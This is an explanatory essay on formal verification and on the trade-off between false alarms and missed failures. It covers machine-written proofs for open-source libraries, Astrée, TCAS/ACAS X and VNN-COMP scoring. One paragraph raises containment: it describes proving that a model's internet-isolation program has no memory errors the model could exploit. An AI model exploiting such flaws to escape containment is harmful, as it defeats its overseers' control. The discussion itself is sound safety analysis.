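Researchers have proved useful facts about very small language models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to pick the largest number in a short list (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*). Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can run the model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. Twenty numbers can form about 10³⁶ lists, which is too many to run.

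Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for proofs based on how the network works, which would be shorter than running it on every list. Roughly, the network gives most of its attention to the largest number in the list and copies that number to the output. A proof can bound how strongly the network favours the largest number and how reliably it copies that number. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks, and proofs based on a more accurate account of the network gave tighter bounds.

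The main obstacle was the part of the weights that had no pattern the researchers could describe. Suppose this part adds 100 small errors of 0.01 each to an output, with no apparent pattern in their signs. The errors will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. Unless the proof shows that they cancel, it must allow for a total of 1. Interval arithmetic loosens bounds in the same way.

Two of these researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, later worked on much larger-scale proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes.

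The team turned these tests into specifications, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each specification stated that one of 239 test programs must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), produced a billion lines of Rocq.

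The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no series of tests could cover a noticeable share of them. While attempting a proof, Claude found bugs in these libraries that the same test programs had missed during years of constant testing.

The proofs have limits that an assessor would need to know:

- They do not cover an input of 64 MB or more, or any use of a library that the 239 test programs leave out.
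- They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves.
- Where Claude first repaired a bug, the proof covers the repaired version and not the copies already in use.

The team could not prove every program, and it is publishing the specifications of some of the unproven ones. Its proofs concern the compiled program that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. Work has also begun on x86, a processor family that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a computer-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

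This is consistent with what the *Singapore Consensus* says about frontier models, because the proofs concern the libraries and not Claude's behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus* also lists the software around a model as a target for proof, including AI-written code and containment measures. A safety case could use a proof that the program isolating a model from the internet has no memory errors the model could exploit. The proof would not cover an employee who copies the model's output to a connected computer.

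### Do cheaper proofs give tighter bounds?

The software proofs are not direct evidence on this question, because "never crashes" contains no numerical bound to tighten. The 64 MB limit restricts which inputs the claim covers, so raising it would extend the claim to more inputs without making it more precise.

Making proofs easier to write can tighten a bound when a short, precise argument exists but takes skill to find. In the simple case of the climbing drone, rewriting the altitude formula lowered the bound from 10 m to 9 m. An AI could search for such rewritings, or for safety certificates that let a verifier check one step instead of hundreds. A bad suggestion would waste time but could not produce a false bound, because the checker would reject it.

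Writing the steps more compactly helps much less when the looseness comes from the number of cases, as it does for ACAS Xu networks that sometimes fail, because branch and bound would still have to check just as many boxes. Reducing that number would require finding a pattern that covers many boxes at once, and the patternless errors in the small transformers suggest that trained networks may not always have one.

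AI has already made verification tools faster to build. A team used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a verifier that came close to the leading tool in 2026 but did not prove more. A team can therefore quickly build a tool that nearly matches the best existing ones, but the result does not show that it can improve on their bounds.

Before developers can prove that a frontier model is safe, they have to specify what counts as a failure. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The 123 libraries came with fuzz tests that already defined failure, but no comparable test defines when a conversation about virology becomes help with a weapon.

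## The cost of false alarms and missed failures

A frontier developer that turns on safeguards as a precaution risks a false alarm to avoid a missed failure. Engineers in older fields have made this trade for decades, and some have published the resulting losses.

The harm a false alarm does depends on when it occurs. During design, it takes up engineers' time and may delay a release, but they can rerun the tool with tighter settings. During operation, it reaches someone who has seconds to react, and it recurs whenever the same situation does.

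### False alarms at design time

Astrée analyses a program's source code and tries to prove that the program never commits a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or storing a number too large for its variable. It over-approximates the program's possible behaviours, so it is sound, meaning it misses none of the errors it checks for, but it can raise false alarms. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, it first reached zero false alarms on the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. AbsInt, which sells the tool, reports that in 2003 Astrée analysed an Airbus flight control program of 132,000 lines in 80 minutes.

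Getting to zero alarms can take a lot of work. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe how engineers at Airbus did it for a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each full analysis took about six hours. The first produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the general settings reduced these to 327. Many of the rest came from a function that interpolates between the entries of a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, which Astrée warned could be zero. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had lost the relation between the two positions, much as interval arithmetic does when a variable occurs twice. The engineers set it to analyse each position separately, and the count fell to 11.

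At least one of the remaining alarms was true. The program added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that holds at most 2,147,483,647. The C language standard does not specify what happens in that case, although most compilers handle it. Souyris and Delmas eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

Engineers need to investigate every alarm from the static analyzer Astrée, because it assumes that the program stops wherever an error occurs. If x lies between 0 and 10 and two successive lines divide by x, Astrée warns only about the first line. A true alarm can therefore hide others. Investigating alarms is slow and prone to error, and an engineer who wrongly dismisses one misses a failure that the tool had detected.

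Astrée is precise because it is specialised. Early versions raised many false overflow warnings about digital filters, because interval bounds on a filter can grow very large even when the filter is stable. The developers solved this by adding a type of set designed for filters. *INS*, a project description from the French research funder ANR, attributes Astrée's zero false alarms to its focus on one class of programs and calls software whose tasks run asynchronously a much harder problem.

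The developers of Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for bugs in many kinds of code, don't claim that it is sound. They learned that users reject a tool that raises too many false alarms. According to a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), they considered more than 30% false reports definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. They chose to raise fewer false alarms even when that meant finding fewer bugs. The first few reports mattered most because users who saw several false ones at the start tended to give up on the tool.

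A tool that meets the 20% target can soon look much worse. *False positives over time* (Reid, 2020) summarises an explanation from Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders, that developers fix the real defects and leave the false reports. Suppose a tool makes 100 reports, 20 of them false, and developers fix 70 of the 80 real defects. Two thirds of the remaining 30 reports are then false, but the other 10 are real defects. Guo and Engler studied which Coverity reports programmers act on, and one developer told them that he or she had skipped some because they seemed to be false positives or "too hard to diagnose".

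### Nuisance alerts in the cockpit

Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible, advises them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots follow the advice.

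Most advisories from the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS concern aircraft in no danger. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 advisories from five busy areas of the United States. About 66% involved aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, a normal and legal separation between an airliner and a light aircraft flying by sight. TCAS treats any aircraft within 600 feet vertically as a possible threat, so it gives an advisory whenever two such aircraft also come close enough horizontally. Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, which is also normal. Around 80 to 85% of the advisories in these situations required little or no change to the flight path, which limits the disruption they cause.

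Some alerts do direct harm. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, simulated millions of encounters and counted near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. With the TCAS collision avoidance system, there were 3.6% as many near collisions as with no system. TCAS caused nearly half of these (1.62 percentage points) by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

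In the successor, ACAS X, designers assign a large numerical penalty to a collision and smaller ones to an alert, a change of advice and so on, and software computes the advice with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert, for instance, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

Holland and colleagues adjusted these costs nine times over fifteen months. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a pilot to start climbing or descending. The team then penalized an alert more heavily the further it departed from what the aircraft was already doing. Compared with TCAS, the final version reduced the risk of a near collision by 59% and disruptive alerts by 28%. The reduction in all alerts is 59% in the paper's abstract but 50% in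 its results section. Better predictions allowed ACAS X to reduce both errors at once, as a tighter bound does for a verifier.

Pilots often fail to follow collision-avoidance advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compared advisories with radar recordings. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight crews and operators, they found that 38% of advisories were flown correctly and that 34% of aircraft moved in the wrong direction. Nuisance alerts may partly explain this, but the study did not examine the reasons, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. A survey of pilots, *TCAS RA Survey*, gave a much lower estimate of the share of advisories not followed, about 11%.

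Even if pilots ignored only 11% of advisories, the remaining risk would rise about fourfold with no change to the software, from 3.6% to 0.89 × 3.6% + 11%, or about 14%. This assumes that an ignored advisory gives no protection and that pilots ignore advisories equally often whether or not the danger is real.

### A worked decision

Suppose an engineer has to accept or reject 1,000 candidate systems. Fifty have a defect that makes one run in 10,000 fail, and the other 950 have no defect. A sound verifier proves none of the defective systems correct, but it also fails to prove 40% of the good ones correct. If the engineer accepts only systems that are proved correct, there are 380 false alarms and no missed failures.

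The engineer could instead run each system 10,000 times and accept it if no run fails. Every good system passes, but a defective one also passes with a probability of (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%, so about 18.4 defective systems get through.

Let F be the cost of rejecting a good system and M the cost of accepting a defective one. Relying on proof costs 380F and relying on tests costs 18.4M, so proof is cheaper once M is more than about 21 times F. In general, the two rules cost the same when

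M/F = (1 − d)r / (d(1 − p)ⁿ),

where d is the share of systems with the defect, r the share of good systems that the verifier rejects, p the failure probability of a defective system and n the number of tests.

| Change to the example | Good systems rejected by proof | Defective systems passed by tests | Proof is cheaper if M/F is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 18.4 | 21 |
| 50,000 tests per system | 380 | 0.34 | 1,100 |
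| Verifier rejects only 10% of good systems | 95 | 18.4 | 5 |
| Only 1% of systems are defective | 396 | 3.7 | 108 |
| Defect shows once in 1,000 runs | 380 | 0.002 | 168,000 |
| Defect shows once in 100,000 runs | 380 | 45 | 8 |

More tests also cost money. Increasing the number of tests per system from 10,000 to 50,000 takes about 2 million extra runs for each additional defective system caught. That is cheap with a fast simulator but infeasible with real flights.

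The last row may overstate the harm from rare defects. If M is proportional to the number of failures in use, a defect that shows once in 100,000 runs does a tenth as much harm per missed system as one that shows once in 10,000. The expected harm left after testing is then proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is largest when p is about 1/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the most harmful defects are those that show about once in 10,000 runs, as in the original example, because testing usually catches more frequent defects and rarer ones seldom cause failures in use.

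The calculation also assumes that the verifier never accepts a defective system. If a bug or a wrong model made it accept 1% of the defective systems, it would let through 0.5 of them on average, compared with 0.34 for 50,000 tests. It would also still reject 380 good systems, so testing would produce fewer missed failures and fewer false alarms, and would be better whatever each kind of error costs.

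An adversary can increase the loss from a missed failure. Suppose this loss (M) is normally 5 times the loss from a false alarm (F), so that requiring 10,000 tests has a lower expected loss than requiring proof. An attacker who finds the defect can trigger it on every run instead of one in 10,000, which could raise M to 50,000 times F. Requiring proof then has the lower expected loss if the chance of an attacker finding the defect is more than about 1 in 3,200. With 50,000 tests, that threshold rises to about 1 in 45.

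An attacker who supplies the system can also hide the defect better. If random runs trigger it only once in a billion times, almost every defective system passes even 50,000 tests, and the ratio in the formula falls to 7.6. The verifier still rejects every defective system, provided its model matches the code that runs and covers the inputs the attacker can use.

### The price of a wrong answer in VNN-COMP

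The scoring in VNN-COMP, the verifiers' competition, amounts to a price list: 10 points for a correct answer, minus 150 for a wrong one and 0 for "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* used the same values as the 2026 round. A tool that is right with probability p can expect

10p − 150(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is more than 150/160, or 93.75%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer.

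That threshold is low for a safety decision. In the worked example, 95% of the systems are good before any testing, so the engineer could meet the threshold by accepting all 1,000 without testing them. If accepting a defective system is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the engineer needs to be about 99.9% sure that a system is good before accepting it. Ten thousand failure-free runs raise that probability to only 98.1%, but 50,000 raise it to 99.96%.

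Even tools that are not sound can gain points under this scoring. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports a proof if the range it finds contains no violation. That range may be too narrow, and its developer describes the verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it correctly settled 559 instances, 204 of them as proofs, and Ladner and colleagues recorded only two incorrect results, so guessing gained it more points than it lost. It placed twelfth of thirteen, mainly because it settled so few instances.

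NeuralSAT came fourth with 2,637 correct answers and 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If each of those 94 drew the full penalty, NeuralSAT lost more than half the points it had earned, before the organisers rescaled the scores. Agate had 955 such answers and ended with a score of zero. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out the counterexamples.

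The competition also deducts the same 150 points for a false proof as for a false claim of a violation. In a safety case, a false proof could put a dangerous system into use, while a false claim of a violation would usually lead to an unnecessary repair. A false proof also loses no points if nobody finds a counterexample. If only half of all wrong answers are discovered, a wrong answer scores −70 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 87.5% likely to be correct. Benchmarks with known answers reduce this problem.

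### Who sets the tolerable failure probability

The ratio of M to F cannot be calculated, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. In aviation, the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours came from decades of expert discussion, as Levy and Perl point out. Engineers then assess how critical each aircraft function is, which determines the highest failure probability allowed for it.

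Katz and colleagues describe committees in which regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers agree on performance standards for collision avoidance. Aviation authorities then approve the equipment. Pilots, who have to deal with the false alarms, therefore have a say in how many the system may produce.

Levy and Perl find no comparable figure in the main laws and frameworks for AI, including the European Union's AI Act. They propose a certificate in two stages:

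1. A public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of inputs the certificate must cover, and publishes both in advance.
2. The developer uses RoMA, which extrapolates from sampled scores, and its extension gRoMA to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. The system passes only if this limit is no higher than δ.

This separation prevents a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the test against the same figures, and the developer must repeat it after each significant update.

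The authority can divide δ among different conditions according to how often they occur. For example, the emergency braking system has a limit of one failure per billion hours. Suppose ordinary sensor noise is always present, glare occurs 1% of the time and a scratched lens 0.1% of the time. The authority could allow 0.5 failures per billion hours from noise alone, 30 per billion hours of glare and 200 per billion hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 failure per billion hours.

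The second stage is much weaker than the first, because sampling cannot in practice confirm a rate of one in a billion. The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if a single misread image could cause a failure, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion.

The stages also conflict. If the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow the range of inputs until they do and mark the rest as uncertified. But the excluded inputs may be the ones on which the network behaves strangely, and the car will still encounter them on the road. An authority could adopt the first stage, with its published limits, and require a different kind of evidence in the second.

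### Search, prove, refine, then sample

Many verification tools try the cheapest way of settling a question first. NNV follows this order in the competition:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of inputs and stops if one violates the specification.
2. It computes a loose but fast over-approximation and stops if this proves the specification.
3. It tries a tighter over-approximation.
4. Where possible, it computes the exact set of outputs, until it has a proof or runs out of time.

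CORA and SuperSimple also search for violations before they attempt a proof, and Sasaki and colleagues describe CROWN-Reach as a combination of a sampling-based search, guaranteed bounds and splitting. No sound tool can prove a false specification, so finding a violation first avoids a proof attempt that would fail. If a search finds a violation with probability v, it saves time on average when it takes less than v times as long as the proof attempt. SuperSimple found violations in about 30% of all instances in 2026, so on problems like these a search saves time on average if it takes less than 30% as long as the proof attempt. Agate runs the search and the proof attempt at the same time.

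The engineer can then test only the systems that the verifier fails to prove. In the worked example, this would mean accepting the 570 good systems that the verifier proves and testing the other 430. The 10 million runs used to test all 1,000 systems would allow about 23,000 runs for each of these 430, and 4.9 defective systems would be accepted instead of 18.4. No good system would be rejected. A system accepted on tests alone would still have about a 1.3% chance of being defective, whereas a proved one would have none.

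The same approach works within a single system. Suppose a verifier proves the hangar drone safe for starting states and winds that make up 98% of its flights, and leaves the other 2% undecided. Engineers can draw conditions from the operating distribution, discard those already proved safe, and simulate only the rest. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 within the undecided part. For all flights together, the limit is 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. Without discarding any conditions, engineers would need 150,000 runs to support the same claim. But if undecided conditions turn out to be ten times as common in real use, the limit is ten times as high.

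A monitor can reduce the remaining risk by landing the drone whenever it enters an undecided condition. This would interrupt one flight in 50. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those flights would have failed, more than 999 in 1,000 of the landings are unnecessary. The verifier's false alarms, which at first took up only engineers' time, then become false alarms in operation, and an operator may be tempted to switch the monitor off. Tightening the bounds before release would reduce the number of these landings without adding risk.

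Developers can also use records from real use to identify which alarms to work on. TCAS broadcasts a report each time it issues an advisory, and the developers of ACAS X tested their versions on more than 100,000 recorded encounters. They also ran simulations and 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that nine months of airline-style operation across the United States then revealed that the system's traffic alerts and tracking still needed changes.
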